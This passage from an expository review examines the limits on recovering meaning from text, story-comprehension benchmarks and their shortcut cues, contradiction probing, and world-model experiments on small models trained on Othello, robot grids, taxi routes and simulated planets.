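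Now let Z be any representation computed from the utterance, such as a model's hidden states. A decoder uses Z to choose among k possible meanings, and p is the probability that it chooses correctly. Cheng and Cotterell's first theorem is

p ≤ 1 − [H(M | U) − H₂(p)] / log(k − 1),

where H₂(p) is the uncertainty about a yes-or-no question whose answer is "yes" with probability p. In words, the more uncertainty the utterance leaves about the meaning, the less often any decoder can be right. Because p appears on both sides, one has to find its largest possible value numerically.

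The proof is short. A representation computed from U cannot add information, so H(M | Z) is at least H(M | U). The rest is Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory. Suppose that the decoder has made its guess and a friend who knows the answer wants to tell you the true meaning. Your friend first says whether the guess is right, which takes H₂(p) bits at most. If it is wrong, which happens with probability 1 − p, your friend must also say which of the other k − 1 meanings is correct, and this takes at most log(k − 1) bits. Together these messages must remove all the uncertainty, so

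H(M | U) ≤ H₂(p) + (1 − p) log(k − 1).

Rearranging this gives the theorem. The proof holds however the representation was produced, so more training data or a larger model cannot raise the upper limit.

### Five suspects

Consider a detective story with five suspects, up to the page before the detective names the culprit. M is the culprit the author has in mind. If all five are equally likely at the outset, the uncertainty about M is log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits, and nobody guessing at that point can have more than a 20% chance of being right.

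Suppose that the clues reduce the uncertainty to 1.2 bits. Since log₂(5 − 1) = 2, the ceiling is the value of p for which

1.2 = H₂(p) + 2(1 − p).

At p = 0.78, H₂(p) is 0.76 and 2(1 − p) is 0.44, which sum to 1.20. So a reader using only the text can get at most about 78% of such mysteries right.

Even an ideal reader may do much worse than 78%. A reader can reach that accuracy only if the clues put 78% of the probability on one suspect and divide the rest equally among the other four. If the clues instead put 50% on the butler, 46% on the doctor and 4% on the gardener, and rule out the other two, the uncertainty is still about 1.2 bits, but the best guess is right only half the time.

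Wagner, Keydar and Abend (2025), in *The Challenge and Reward of Fair Play in Narrative*, define an ideal reader of this sort, who knows everything about how such stories are written and can still be unsure who committed the crime. Their example is *The Mystery of Edwin Drood*, which Charles Dickens left unfinished when he died. If Dickens had already chosen an ending and told a friend, the missing information would belong to I(M; C | U), because the context would reveal the ending. If he hadn't chosen one, no amount of context would reveal it.

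The calculation also works in reverse, so one reader's success rate limits how much uncertainty the text can contain. *True Detective* (2022) uses short whodunits from a puzzle platform whose users find the right answer 47% of the time on average, but the ten best solvers are right 80–90% of the time. If every puzzle had five suspects, an 80% success rate would mean that the text left at most about 1.12 bits of uncertainty about the culprit. Most readers may fail only because they missed the clues. Similarly, a probe that fails to find something in a model's hidden states may have missed information that is there.

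### Experiments with symbols, pronouns and colours

Experiments can show how close decoders come to the proven ceiling on accuracy. Cheng and Cotterell began with six artificial languages, each with ten meanings, ten contexts and fifteen symbols. Ten of the symbols each had one fixed meaning, while the other five could have any of the ten meanings, depending on the context. They varied how often speakers of each language used the fixed symbols, then trained a small network to predict the meaning from the symbol alone. Accuracy rose as the symbols became more informative, but never exceeded the ceiling.

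The theorem's ceiling was often well above the accuracy any guesser could achieve, though. In the language where speakers use fixed symbols 40% of the time, a perfect guesser gets all of those right and one in ten of the rest, or 46% in total, while the ceiling is about 66%.

The first test on natural language used Mandarin, whose speakers can drop a pronoun when the listener can work out who they mean. For example, a speaker can ask "Have chewing gum?" without saying "you". The data were television subtitles that Wang, Tu and colleagues (2018) had collected for machine translation research in *Translating Pro-Drop Languages with Reconstruction Models*. Cheng and Cotterell selected about 905,000 lines with exactly one pronoun, which speakers had dropped in 20.3% of them. They trained decoders on a sample of these lines to predict the pronoun from the hidden states of six models, three of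 which had also been trained on images.

The ceiling on accuracy was about 94%. A simple rule that copies the pronoun when it is present and otherwise guesses "I" scored 85%, which means it was right in only about a quarter of the cases with a dropped pronoun. None of the models did much better than this rule. Training on images made little difference, which is unsurprising because the models were not given any images from the programmes.

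This is weaker evidence for the ceiling than it appears. Cheng and Cotterell calculated the 94% from only 13 possible forms, the pronouns and a blank, but the models read the whole line. Other words in the line can help identify a missing pronoun, so the true ceiling could be higher, and a model that beat 94% would not have contradicted the theorem. The answers are also imperfect, because Wang and colleagues' software inferred the dropped pronouns from the English translations, with an accuracy score (F1) of 93%.

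The colour experiment used a game from *Colors in Context* (Monroe, Hawkins and colleagues, 2017). Two players see the same three colour chips, and one describes a target chip so that the other can click on it. The listener chose correctly in 97% of rounds when the colours were far apart and in 83% when all three were close together. Cheng and Cotterell kept 38,975 successful rounds and tested how well decoders could recover the target colour from the description alone, without the chips. They counted a guess as correct if it was within 0.2 of the target in a colour space whose three dimensions each run from 0 to 1. The estimated ceiling on accuracy was 70%, and every model scored below it. People say "blue" for many blues, and the listener needs the other chips to know which one the speaker means.

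This ceiling comes from a second theorem, which covers meanings that vary continuously, and its proof has a gap. Cheng and Cotterell place marker points in the colour space, at least twice the permitted error apart. They assume that any guess within the permitted error is enough to identify the marker nearest to the true colour, but this is false for colours about halfway between two markers.

In a simpler case, the formula gives a ceiling that is too low. Suppose the meanings are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, the permitted error is 0.1, and the speaker says which fifth of the range the number is in. The listener can always succeed by guessing the middle of that fifth. But the formula gives a ceiling of about 84%, because the markers are at the edges of the fifths (0, 0.2, 0.4 and so on) and the listener never knows which marker is nearer. The 70% for colours is therefore an estimate,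 not a proven limit. The theorem about choosing among a fixed set of meanings, which covers the five suspects, is unaffected.

### Reading the whole story

Cheng and Cotterell count earlier conversation as part of the context, so their decoders had to manage without it. A language model reading a story has all the earlier sentences in its input. To see what this changes, divide the context C into the surrounding text, T, and everything else, W. Then

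I(M; C | U) = I(M; T | U) + I(M; W | U, T).

A model that reads the surrounding text has access to the information in the first term on the right and lacks only what W would add.

Yang, Tong and colleagues (2019), in *Recovering Dropped Pronouns in Chinese Conversations via Modeling Their Referents*, report that 97% of the dropped pronouns in their data can be inferred from the five sentences before and the two after. Cheng and Cotterell suggest that viewers of the television programmes rely on what they see and on the social situation, but the previous few lines of dialogue may often be enough. A model can still use this context poorly. Yang and colleagues' network read all seven sentences but scored only about 46 out of 100 on text messages.

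The same is true in the example of Mary's ball. From "She carried it to the garden" alone, a reader can't tell who went to the garden or what she took there, but the three sentences before it settle both questions. If M is the location of the ball and U is the whole text up to that point, then H(M | U) = 0, and the theorem allows a decoder to be right 100% of the time. The same holds for any other fact about the story world that the text settles, including Tom's false belief.

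The maximum accuracy in recovering meaning from a text falls below 100% only where the text leaves something open, as an unfinished mystery does. The same limit applies to human readers of that text.

Even when the ceiling is 100%, a particular model may fall short of it, and reaching it would not show that the model keeps track of events. The theorem applies to every representation computed from the text, including an exact copy of the text, and a sufficiently good decoder could work out from that copy where the ball is.

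## Story comprehension tests and planted contradictions

One way to test whether a language model follows stories is to ask it questions that the text settles, such as where a ball is, and count the right answers. But a program can often find the right answer without following the story, as happened with one of the best-known tests in the field.

### Choosing between two endings

In *A Corpus and Cloze Evaluation for Deeper Understanding of Commonsense Stories*, Mostafazadeh, Chambers and colleagues (2016) wanted to replace an older test in which programs guessed a missing event from a chain of verbs. Programs had scored well on that test with shallow methods, such as always guessing that somebody "said" something.

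In the replacement, the Story Cloze Test, a program is given four sentences of an everyday story and chooses between two possible fifth sentences. In one item, Karen's new college roommate invites her to a concert, Karen happily agrees, and the show is exhilarating. The right ending is that the two became good friends, and the wrong one is that Karen hated her roommate. Crowd workers wrote both endings, each of which had to make sense on its own. The researchers kept an item only if three other workers all agreed about both endings, which left 3,742 of 13,500 items.

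People scored 100%, partly because the filter had removed every item on which they disagreed. Programs that matched the endings to the story by shared words or by mood scored about 50%, which is chance, and the best neural network scored 58.5%. Mostafazadeh and colleagues thought it "safe to say" that any model that did well must have some deeper understanding of stories.

About a year later, *The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style* (Schwartz, Sap and colleagues, 2017) showed that this was wrong. It described a simple classifier trained on the endings alone, using their length, short runs of characters, and word patterns in which parts of speech replaced the nouns, verbs and other content words. The classifier picked the right ending 72.4% of the time, while a language model that was given the stories reached only 67.7%. People write differently when asked for a bad ending,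 and differences in personal style can't explain the result because the same worker wrote both endings of each item. The wrong endings were slightly shorter (8.47 words on average, against 8.75), had fewer pronouns and contained more negative words such as "hates".

Sharma, Allen and colleagues (2018), in *Tackling the Story Ending Biases in The Story Cloze Test*, rebuilt the test by having workers alter the last sentence of a finished five-sentence story until the story no longer made sense. The new sentence had to be within three words of the original's length, and workers could not just insert "not". The accuracy of a classifier that saw only the endings fell from 71.5% on the old test to 64.4% on the new one. The accuracy of the best earlier program, which was supposed to use the sequence of events, fell from 77.6% to 60.8%, so much of its success had probably come from the same cues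 in the endings.

The revision didn't remove all of the clues in the endings. Cui, Che and colleagues (2019), in *Discriminative Sentence Modeling for Story Ending Prediction*, combined BERT with a network of their own and got 90.1% on the original test and 82.0% on the revised one. With the stories removed, the same system still scored 80.6% and 69.1%. Most of the benefit of having the story came from its fourth sentence, and leaving out any one of the first three changed the score by half a point at most. Shuffling the story's sentences lowered the score by 0.8 points on the original test and 3.2 on the revised one.

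Cui and colleagues infer that the models treat the sentences as separate clues and not as a sequence of events. They may be right, but shuffling is weaker evidence for this than it looks. When Mostafazadeh and colleagues asked crowd workers to put shuffled stories back in order, 82.4% of the attempts on a random sample of stories were perfect. A reader who can restore the order loses little from shuffling, so we'd expect a small drop from a good reader as well as from one that ignores order.

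### Twenty-five pairs of stories

The two endings of a Story Cloze item necessarily differ in wording. Psychologists of reading avoid this by keeping the critical sentence the same and changing something earlier, so that the sentence fits one version of the story and contradicts the other. De Langis, Öncel and colleagues (2026) applied this design to language models in *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian*.

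De Langis and colleagues tested six open models, two of which write out their reasoning before they answer, on 25 pairs of stories. In the story that gives their paper its title, Mary orders a cheeseburger and fries. Earlier in the story, she either never worries about her diet or has been a strict vegetarian for ten years, depending on the version. The two versions have identical openings and conclusions. Eighteen of the pairs come from experiments on human readers, who notice such contradictions at once even when the contradictory sentence fits its immediate surroundings. The researchers wrote the other seven with help from the chatbot Claude.

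They measured the models' reactions in several ways. One was perplexity, which expresses how badly a model predicted a piece of text. For a critical sentence with tokens t₁ to tₙ,

PPL = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(tᵢ | all earlier text)).

If the perplexity doubles, the model gave each token half the probability on average. They also trained linear probes to tell from a single hidden state whether a story was the coherent or the incoherent version. One set used the hidden state at the last token of the critical sentence, and another used the one at the last token of the story. Both versions of a story went into the same fold, so no probe was tested on a story after training on its other version. Finally, they asked each model to rate each story's coherence from 1 to 7, using 30 variants of the prompt.

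The table gives each measure's accuracy, in per cent, at separating coherent from incoherent stories.

| Model | Probe at critical sentence | Probe at story's end | Perplexity | Coherence rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85.0 | 66.7 | 88.0 | 59.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94.2 | 81.7 | 88.0 | 76.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 80.0 | 68.3 | 68.9 | 72.0 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 95.8 | 81.7 | 83.0 | 70.7 |
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B (reasoning) | 85.0 | 60.0 | 84.5 | 51.7 |
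| Qwen3 8B (reasoning) | 84.2 | 62.5 | 77.2 | 73.7 |

At the critical sentence, the probes were at least 80% accurate. By the end of the story, accuracy had fallen to between 60% and 68% in the smaller models. The explicit ratings distinguished coherent from incoherent stories even less well. Llama 3.1 70B had the largest gap, averaging 6.47 for coherent stories and 4.61 for incoherent ones, but Qwen2.5 7B averaged 6.63 and 6.61, and the gap was less than a point for four of the six models. Asking for a true-or-false verdict did not help. The reasoning models' outputs sometimes flagged harmless details as problems. For example, Qwen3's output called it "a bit odd" that a man named Bill exercised before and after his walks.

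### Do the models know more than they say?

De Langis and colleagues suggest that a model may register a contradiction internally and still be unable to report it. If so, comprehension questions underestimate what models represent. But detecting the contradiction with a probe was an easier task, because the researchers chose where to apply the probe and trained it on labelled examples. A model giving a rating had to find the contradiction unaided, then decide how much one lapse should count against an otherwise fine story. A score of 6 out of 7 might be reasonable. The study compares models with human reading times but not with human ratings, so we can't tell how differently people would have rated the versions with and without the contradiction.

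It is also unclear whether the probe detects inconsistency or only surprise. A vegetarian ordering a cheeseburger is both inconsistent and surprising, and "cheeseburger" is an unlikely word after "vegetarian" no matter who orders it. To separate the two, de Langis and colleagues used a third version of the stories that resolves the conflict. Joan, who has just met Mary, overhears people discussing a strict vegetarian and wrongly assumes they mean Mary. Mary's cheeseburger is now consistent with the facts, but a reader can only see this by separating Joan's belief from the truth, much as with Tom and the ball.

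Probes trained to separate these explained stories from the incoherent ones did badly, with accuracies of 41% to 64%. De Langis and colleagues say that the two largest models, at 62% and 64%, were above chance. That is generous. If the test used all 25 stories in both versions, 64% is 32 right out of 50, and a coin would do at least that well about 3% of the time. The reported figures also come from whichever layer did best, and a 70B model has dozens of layers to choose from. (The accuracies of 80% and more in the main experiment are much too high to explain in this way.)

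So the probes probably don't detect inconsistency itself. Surprise doesn't fully explain the results either. A probe that detected surprise or vegetarian vocabulary should have separated the explained stories from the coherent ones, but accuracy on that comparison was only 43% to 54%. Perhaps the explained stories fall between the coherent and contradictory ones, since human readers also find that an explanation removes only part of the difficulty. With so few stories, the result could equally be noise.

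The hidden state at the critical sentence also carries information about earlier text, where the two versions differ. A probe might pick up on the emphatic way the incoherent versions describe a trait ("strict", "for ten years"). An easy further control would be to test the probe just before Mary orders. If it could already tell the versions apart at that point, it would not be detecting a contradiction.

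Probe accuracy may fall at the end of the story even if the model still has access to the contradiction, as de Langis and colleagues acknowledge. Each layer can draw on the hidden states of earlier tokens, so the information may stay in the hidden states at "cheeseburger" without being copied to later tokens. They find some support for the idea that models lose access to it, since Llama 3.1 70B has the most accurate ratings and ties for the best probe accuracy at the end. But Qwen3 8B has the second-most accurate ratings and one of the lowest probe accuracies at the end, so the pattern across the six models is weak. Activation patching at the critical sentence could settle which explanation is right.

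### Broken settings and broken characters

The other main finding is that the models were more sensitive to contradictions of setting than of character, a difference human readers did not show. In ten of the stories, an event conflicts with its setting, as when a family on holiday in the desert gets caught in a rainstorm. In the other fifteen, a character acts against an established trait, as Mary does. De Langis and colleagues suggest that models rely on general knowledge, such as what desert weather is like, more than on what the story has established about Mary.

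The evidence for this idea is thin. One piece of evidence is that perplexity rises more when an event contradicts a setting than when it contradicts a trait. In Llama 3.1 70B, on the 18 original pairs, average perplexity went from 16.0 to 31.3 for settings and from 6.3 to 11.7 for traits. The first increase is about three times as large as the second, but both are close to a doubling. Perplexity is an exponential, so the ratio is the better comparison, and across all six models it ranges from about 1.5 to 2.2 for both types. The absolute increase is larger for settings because those sentences were harder to predict to begin with. The other evidence is that the probes did better on settings, but that comparison used ten pairs of stories for settings and fifteen for traits.

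The evidence from human readers is weaker. People took an average of 1,968 milliseconds to read the critical sentence in setting stories and 1,914 in trait stories, but the difference was not significant. These averages measure how long people spend on each type of story, not how much a contradiction slows them down in each. De Langis and colleagues did not compare the slowdowns because they had too little data. Human readers may well have the same asymmetry.

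### Finding plot holes

The contradiction study used small stories and open models, most of them released in 2024. Plot-hole detection is closer to what an editor does, because a program has to read a whole story and determine whether any part contradicts another.

*Finding Flawed Fictions* (Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov, 2025) introduces a test built by planting contradictions in old short stories. The software picks a fact from the first act of a story, has an OpenAI model rewrite the story as if the fact were false, and then joins the original first act to the rest of the rewritten version. Human annotators accepted about 70% of the results. The final collection has 207 flawed stories and 207 untouched ones, averaging 731 words.

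Nine undergraduates studying English correctly judged whether a story contained a flaw 76% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also scored 76% and OpenAI's o1 scored 71%, while several open models stayed close to the 50% expected from guessing. Ahuja and colleagues also scored whether a reader who spotted a flaw could point to the sentences that contradict each other. On this measure, the students scored 0.68 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.67, while always answering "no error" would score 0.50.

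The pointing task matters because a classifier could in principle do the yes-or-no task by learning to recognise machine prose, just as Schwartz's classifier recognised bad endings. This is possible because a language model rewrote parts of the flawed stories but none of the flawless ones. More reassuringly, a baseline that checked every pair of sentences in isolation for contradictions got 53% on the yes-or-no task and 0.04 on the pointing task. Sentences that seem contradictory on their own are often compatible in context (a door may be locked on one page and open on the next), so success requires some use of what happens in between.

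On stories averaging 2,703 words, the best model's score (o1) fell to 61%. Ahuja and colleagues report no human score for these longer stories. All of the models are several generations old, dating from 2024 or early 2025, so these scores show only what models could do then.

The same researchers used their best detector on stories written by models. It found contradictions in 14% of the original fairy tales but in 27% to 53% of modern retellings by various models. In one summary by Claude 3.5 Haiku, a dragon who has gone to sleep for a year chases the prince, because the summary leaves out the scene in which his brothers wake him. *Lost in Stories* (2026) reports that contradictions of fact and time are still common in long stories by more recent models. Counts like these depend heavily on the detector, though. *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* (2026) compares an automatic judge with human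 readers on 36 generated stories. The readers confirmed only four of the eight types of error the judge had flagged, and found one it had missed.

### Questions about whole novels

Novels are also difficult to use because a model's training data may include plot summaries and criticism of a famous book, allowing it to answer from memory. Karpinska, Thai and colleagues (2024), in *One Thousand and One Pairs*, therefore chose 67 recently published books and had readers write pairs of nearly identical claims about them, one true and one false. In their benchmark, NoCha, a model gets credit only if it judges both claims correctly, so guessing at random on each claim would score 25%. People found the task easy, but the best model at the time, OpenAI's GPT-4o, scored 55.8%.

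Later benchmarks use different tasks. *PRELUDE* (2025) tests whether models can judge if an invented backstory for a character is consistent with the original novel. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored more than 15% below human readers, and models often reached the right verdict through faulty reasoning. *NovelHopQA* (2025) reports that accuracy falls both as the excerpt grows from 64,000 to 128,000 tokens and as the question requires more steps. *Too Long, Didn’t Model* (2026) tested seven frontier models on summarising the plot, describing the story world and estimating how much time had passed. None gave stable results beyond 64,000 tokens, about the length of a short novel.

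A model that fails on a whole novel may have misunderstood the relevant passage or never found it. *Narrative World Model* (2026) distinguishes these two failures using 176 questions about long fiction. When given the chapter that contained the answer, Claude Opus 4.8 got all 176 right and Gemini 3.1 Pro got 175. When standard search software chose the passages instead, both models scored 17.6%. Opus 4.8's perfect score is less impressive because it had vetted the questions, but Gemini's result does not have that problem.

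As of mid-2026, the best models hardly ever misread a chapter when asked about its contents, so any account of their abilities that relies on failures from 2024 is out of date. However, questions that can be answered from one chapter don't test whether a model can follow a change across the whole book.

### What a high score would establish

If a current model got every item right on a test like NoCha, with new books and carefully matched claims, that would be good evidence that it can work out from the text who did what. The matched wording would rule out the cues that spoiled the Story Cloze Test, and the new books would rule out memory. But I(Z; h) and the other quantities defined earlier would still be unknown, because the test doesn't examine hidden states.

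In particular, the score would not show how a model reached its answer. The model could update something like a situation model with each sentence, or it could do very little until the question arrives and then search the earlier text for the last sentence in which the ball moved. Both methods give "garden". Entity-tracking tests, which move many objects many times, make the search harder but do not rule it out. Reasoning models can also write down who has what as they go, in which case the account is in their notes and not necessarily in their hidden states. Scores are more informative in ablation experiments, such as those on story completion.

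Low scores are also ambiguous. The English students got about a quarter of the plot-hole stories wrong, but that doesn't show they had no situation model. Ahuja and colleagues found that the students' mistakes came mostly from overlooking details. The models instead took a character's bluff for a contradiction, objected to magic in fairy tales, or miscounted the surviving characters. An error like the miscount is more useful than the total score because it identifies a fact about the story world that the model got wrong, which an experimenter can then look for in the hidden states.

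## Small models trained on artificial languages and worlds

Comprehension scores are hard to interpret partly because outsiders rarely know what text a model was trained on. Researchers can avoid this problem by writing a program that simulates a small world and produces text about it, then training a new model on that text alone. They then know all of the model's training text, as well as facts that aren't in the text, such as where a robot was standing halfway through a journey. If the model's hidden states encode those facts, the model must have learned to represent them from text alone, unless the probe computed them itself. Studies of pretrained models have only part of this control. In *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations*, a simulator recorded who was where after every sentence, but the model had already been trained on other text.

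### A language of true and false

Merrill and colleagues proved that a learner with an oracle can master any strongly transparent language. *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* tests whether ordinary training achieves this. Its artificial language has T (true), F (false), "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬) and brackets. The training text was about 819 million equations between formulas with the same truth value, such as (T ∧ F)=(F ∨ F). T and F never stood alone on either side, so no equation stated outright that a formula was true.

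The researchers trained two models from scratch, each with about 87 million parameters. One predicted the next symbol, like GPT-2, and the other filled in blanks, like BERT. A simple probe then used the models' hidden states for two new formulas to determine whether their truth values matched. It was right 98.8% of the time with the next-symbol model, compared with 50% for an untrained copy. The researchers also tested the models without a probe, by comparing the probabilities they gave to T and F in a blank. The next-symbol model scored 97.0% on this test. The fill-in model scored 95.4%, although the same probe had scored only 50.1% on its hidden states. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the information.

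Next, the researchers made the meaning of T and F depend on context. In the altered language, (¬T) reverses every T on the other side of an "and" or "or". The formula ((¬T) ∨ T) is normally true because its right half is true, but now the right-hand T means false, so the whole formula is false. This change made the language harder to learn. The next-symbol model still learned much of it, though its probe score fell to 79.9% and its score on blanks to 91.1%. The fill-in model dropped to chance on both.

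This success depended on trivial equations of the form a=a in the training data, without which the probe did no better than chance. People seldom write the equivalent in ordinary language, such as "Corgis are corgis", and the researchers did not test whether a small share of such sentences would be enough.

The experiment also shows that the form of a text can leave its meaning undetermined. If T meant false, F meant true, and "and" and "or" exchanged meanings, every equation in the training text would still hold, so no learner could tell from the equations which reading was intended. The model can learn which formulas have the same truth value without learning which of them are true, much as in the English* thought experiment.

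The researchers then tested English sentences about people's minds. Someone may want to meet Yuri Gagarin without wanting to meet the first person in space, if she doesn't know they are the same person. Tom may want to go where the ball is without wanting to go to the garden, if he doesn't know the ball is there. Probes on the largest GPT-2 and BERT models could not distinguish such sentences from ones where the two descriptions are interchangeable, scoring 50.4% and 51.0%. But BERT dates from 2018 and GPT-2 from 2019, and a probe can miss a lot, as the results for the fill-in model showed.

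### A robot's unseen steps

Jin and Rinard (2024) studied sequences of events in *Latent Causal Probing*. Each of their million training texts gave a robot's starting position on an 8×8 grid, the final state of the grid, and then the 6 to 10 actions that led from one to the other. The robot could move, turn left or right, and put down or pick up a marker. A comparable story would state that a ball began in the kitchen and ended in the garden, then list what everyone did, without saying where the ball was in between.

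Jin and Rinard describe this with a structural causal model, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. Each state of the grid, sₜ, results from the previous state and the latest action, pₜ:

sₜ = f(sₜ₋₁, pₜ).

The text shows the first state, the last state and the actions, but hides the states in between. Inferring those states would help the model predict the actions. For example, if the robot is one square short of its destination, the last action is probably "move". After training, the model wrote correct programs for 92.4% of new pairs of grids.

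Probes then tried to recover the robot's position, its direction and whether it faced a rock after each action in random new programs. The researchers replaced the final grid in these texts with a copy of the first, so that the text did not reveal where the robot ended up. But a probe might simply learn to execute the program itself. To control for this, Jin and Rinard invented a second world in which "turn right" turns the robot left, "turn left" moves it forward and "move" turns it right. They trained new probes on the same hidden states to predict where the robot would be in that world. The two worlds are equally complicated, so a probe doing all the work should do equally well in both. The researchers prove that

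model's contribution ≥ accuracy in the real world − accuracy in the invented world.

The most powerful probe was about 51% accurate for steps 6 to 10, which the training texts had shown as final states. That was roughly 15 points better than in the invented world. For steps 1 to 5 and 11 to 15, which the training texts had never shown, it was about 58% accurate, but only about 7 points better than in the invented world. Raw accuracy alone would therefore be misleading, because it was higher for the states that were missing from training.

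The training texts do not fully determine those unseen states. For example, "put down a marker" could teleport the robot and a later "turn right" could bring it back, and the final grid would be the same. Probes trained only on the familiar steps still kept a positive advantage on the unfamiliar ones. This suggests that the model had extended the ordinary meanings of the actions beyond its training data.

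The control can miss real knowledge. When the invented world only swapped left and right, the advantage vanished, probably because the robot's path in that world is mostly a mirror image of its real path and so is easy to work out from it. Jin and Rinard did not edit the hidden states either, so their experiment doesn't show whether the model uses the information in them.

### The Othello board

Much of this work follows an experiment with the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs, and each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. A list of moves therefore doesn't show what the board looks like. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small model on the move lists of 20 million random games. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time. When they trained it without any games that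 began with one of the four possible openings, the error rate was 0.02%, which rules out simple memorisation.

A nonlinear probe misclassified as few as 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% for an untrained network. Li and colleagues then edited the hidden states until the probe classified one disc as the other colour. They repeated the edit at later layers because these draw on earlier, unedited states. The model's predictions shifted towards moves that were legal on the edited board, which is evidence that the model uses its representation of the board to predict moves.

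Linear probes failed in the original study, with errors above 20%. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that the probes succeed if the labels are "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white", and that adding a simple vector then changes the model's moves. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) extended the work to seven language models and recovered the board with up to 99% accuracy.

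### Good directions from an incoherent map

A model can predict legal moves almost perfectly without representing the board. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until all are full. If the columns are 1,000 discs tall, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

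Vafa and colleagues therefore test longer continuations. If two sequences lead to the same state, a model should allow the same continuations after both. If they lead to different states, it should allow some continuations after only one of them. They apply these tests to models trained on turn-by-turn directions between the start and end points of Manhattan taxi rides. The table gives results in per cent for three kinds of training route.

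| Training routes | Next turn legal | Location decoded by probe | Same state treated alike | Different states distinguished (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 100 | 91 | 10 | 20 |
| Shortest paths with simulated traffic | 100 | 92 | 5 | 24 |
| Random walks | 100 | 99 | 50 | 100 |

The researchers also reconstructed the street map that best fitted routes generated by the random-walk model. It contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. Correct routes with random errors added at the same rate gave a much cleaner map, so random errors alone do not explain these flaws. The researchers then forced detours by replacing 10% of turns with the legal turn the model ranked lowest. The shortest-path model completed only 6% of its routes under this test, while the random-walk model still completed nearly all of its routes.

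Some of these scores are less bad than they look. A perfect predictor of shortest paths would give no probability to legal but pointless turns, so it would also do badly on a test that requires distinguishing states by every legal route. The test of whether a model treats the same state alike is also strict, because a single disagreement counts as failure. But a score of 10% on this test is still poor, because the shortest way from a given corner to a given destination doesn't depend on how the driver reached the corner.

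Othello models showed a similar contrast. The model trained on random games did well on both tests, while the one trained on championship games did badly and failed as soon as the researchers forced unexpected moves. Expert players avoid bad moves, so their games provide less information about the rules. The championship collection was also over 100 times smaller, which alone could explain the difference. But in the taxi experiment, there were ten times as many routes with simulated traffic as plain shortest paths, and training on them brought little improvement, so variety seems to matter more than quantity.

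### Planets, forces and ellipses

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues later tested how a trained model learns a new task from a little data. They trained a model on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems, and its predictions were almost perfect (R² above 0.9999, where the maximum is 1). Then they trained it further to predict gravitational force and searched for a formula that fitted its answers. Newton's law makes force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. The search returned different nonsensical formulas for different samples of solar systems, including cos(cos(2.19m₁)) for one sample. For a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the search returned Newton's law every time.

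Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace part of this failure to the way the earlier study turned positions into text. It divided each coordinate into 7,000 tokens, and the model began training with no way to tell that neighbouring tokens stood for neighbouring places. Liu and colleagues instead used continuous coordinates and added noise to the inputs during training. A model that could look back 100 steps then carried almost exact information about the shape of each orbit, the ellipse Kepler described, but less accurate information about force. Limiting the model to the last two positions reversed this, and force became almost perfectly decodable.

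The long-memory model also predicted orbits more accurately, so it had learned a coherent and useful account other than Newton's. This is a good counterexample to the idea that a model has no account at all if it fails a test for a particular one. However, the evidence comes from linear probes on a simplified version of the problem, and it doesn't include edits to the model's internal representations that would show the model uses them.

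The 2025 study also revisited Othello. After further training on arbitrary labels attached to boards, a transformer should give the same answer for two games that end in the same position. The model already trained on Othello was no more consistent than an untrained one (0.703 against 0.708, where 1 is perfect). This result is compatible with the editing experiments, which show that a model uses the board to choose moves, because Vafa and colleagues measure how readily a model learns to use the board for other tasks. They also found that models which reconstructed the board wrongly often had "enough of" it right to determine the legal moves.

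### Why prediction sometimes requires a board

Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, investigated how much information about the board a network needs to predict moves. They trained the same type of network on four versions of Othello. In two of them, a player could place a disc next to any of their own discs, and in two, discs never changed colour. In the table, a decoding score of 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing each square's most common contents. The effect of an edit ranges from −1, where the predicted moves still fit the original board, to +1, where they fit the edited board.

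| Rules | Board decoded from hidden states | Board decoded from move list alone | Effect of editing one disc |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.975 | 0.792 | +0.82 |
| Easier placement | 0.947 | 0.888 | +0.35 |
| Easier placement, no colour changes | 0.988 | 0.988 | −0.23 |
| Standard placement, no colour changes | 1.000 | 1.000 | −0.95 |

The board was easiest to decode in the version where editing it had the least effect. In that version, every game fills the board with the same pattern of colours, so a model that represents which squares are full does not need to represent their colours. The failed edit in the third version is harder to explain, because legal moves there still depend on colour. A different editing method, fitted to a single point in the game, worked on that version, so a failed edit may only mean that the researchers used the wrong method.

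Brodjian and colleagues explain the pattern with a concept from physics, the causal state. Two histories x and x′ belong to the same causal state exactly when

P(future | x) = P(future | x′).

An ideal predictor must keep any distinction that affects what comes next and can discard the rest. One experiment tested this by training models on views of two moving discs. In one version, each new frame came from a viewpoint the model couldn't predict, so its hidden state had to be useful for every viewpoint. The effect of editing the discs' positions rose from +0.21 to +0.55. The gain disappeared when the model could consult the whole history after learning the viewpoint. A language model reading a story can also look back at earlier text, so it may have little need for a running record of where everything is.

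### Generated stories

Generated stories bring these methods closer to narrative. StorySim, the generator in *Language Models Might Not Understand You* (2025), takes a set of characters, a map of connected places and a list of fixed events, then fills in the remaining events at random within the rules. The experimenter knows where every character is at every step, but the study used the stories to test models that had already been trained. In *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories*, Finke, Sreedhara and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on a collection of simple stories, 2 million in English and 2 million in Japanese. Their prompts controlled general characteristics of the stories, which is less precise than a simulator's record of every object after every sentence. Training a model from scratch on StorySim's output and then editing its hidden states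 would combine a precise record of each story with control over what the model learns from.

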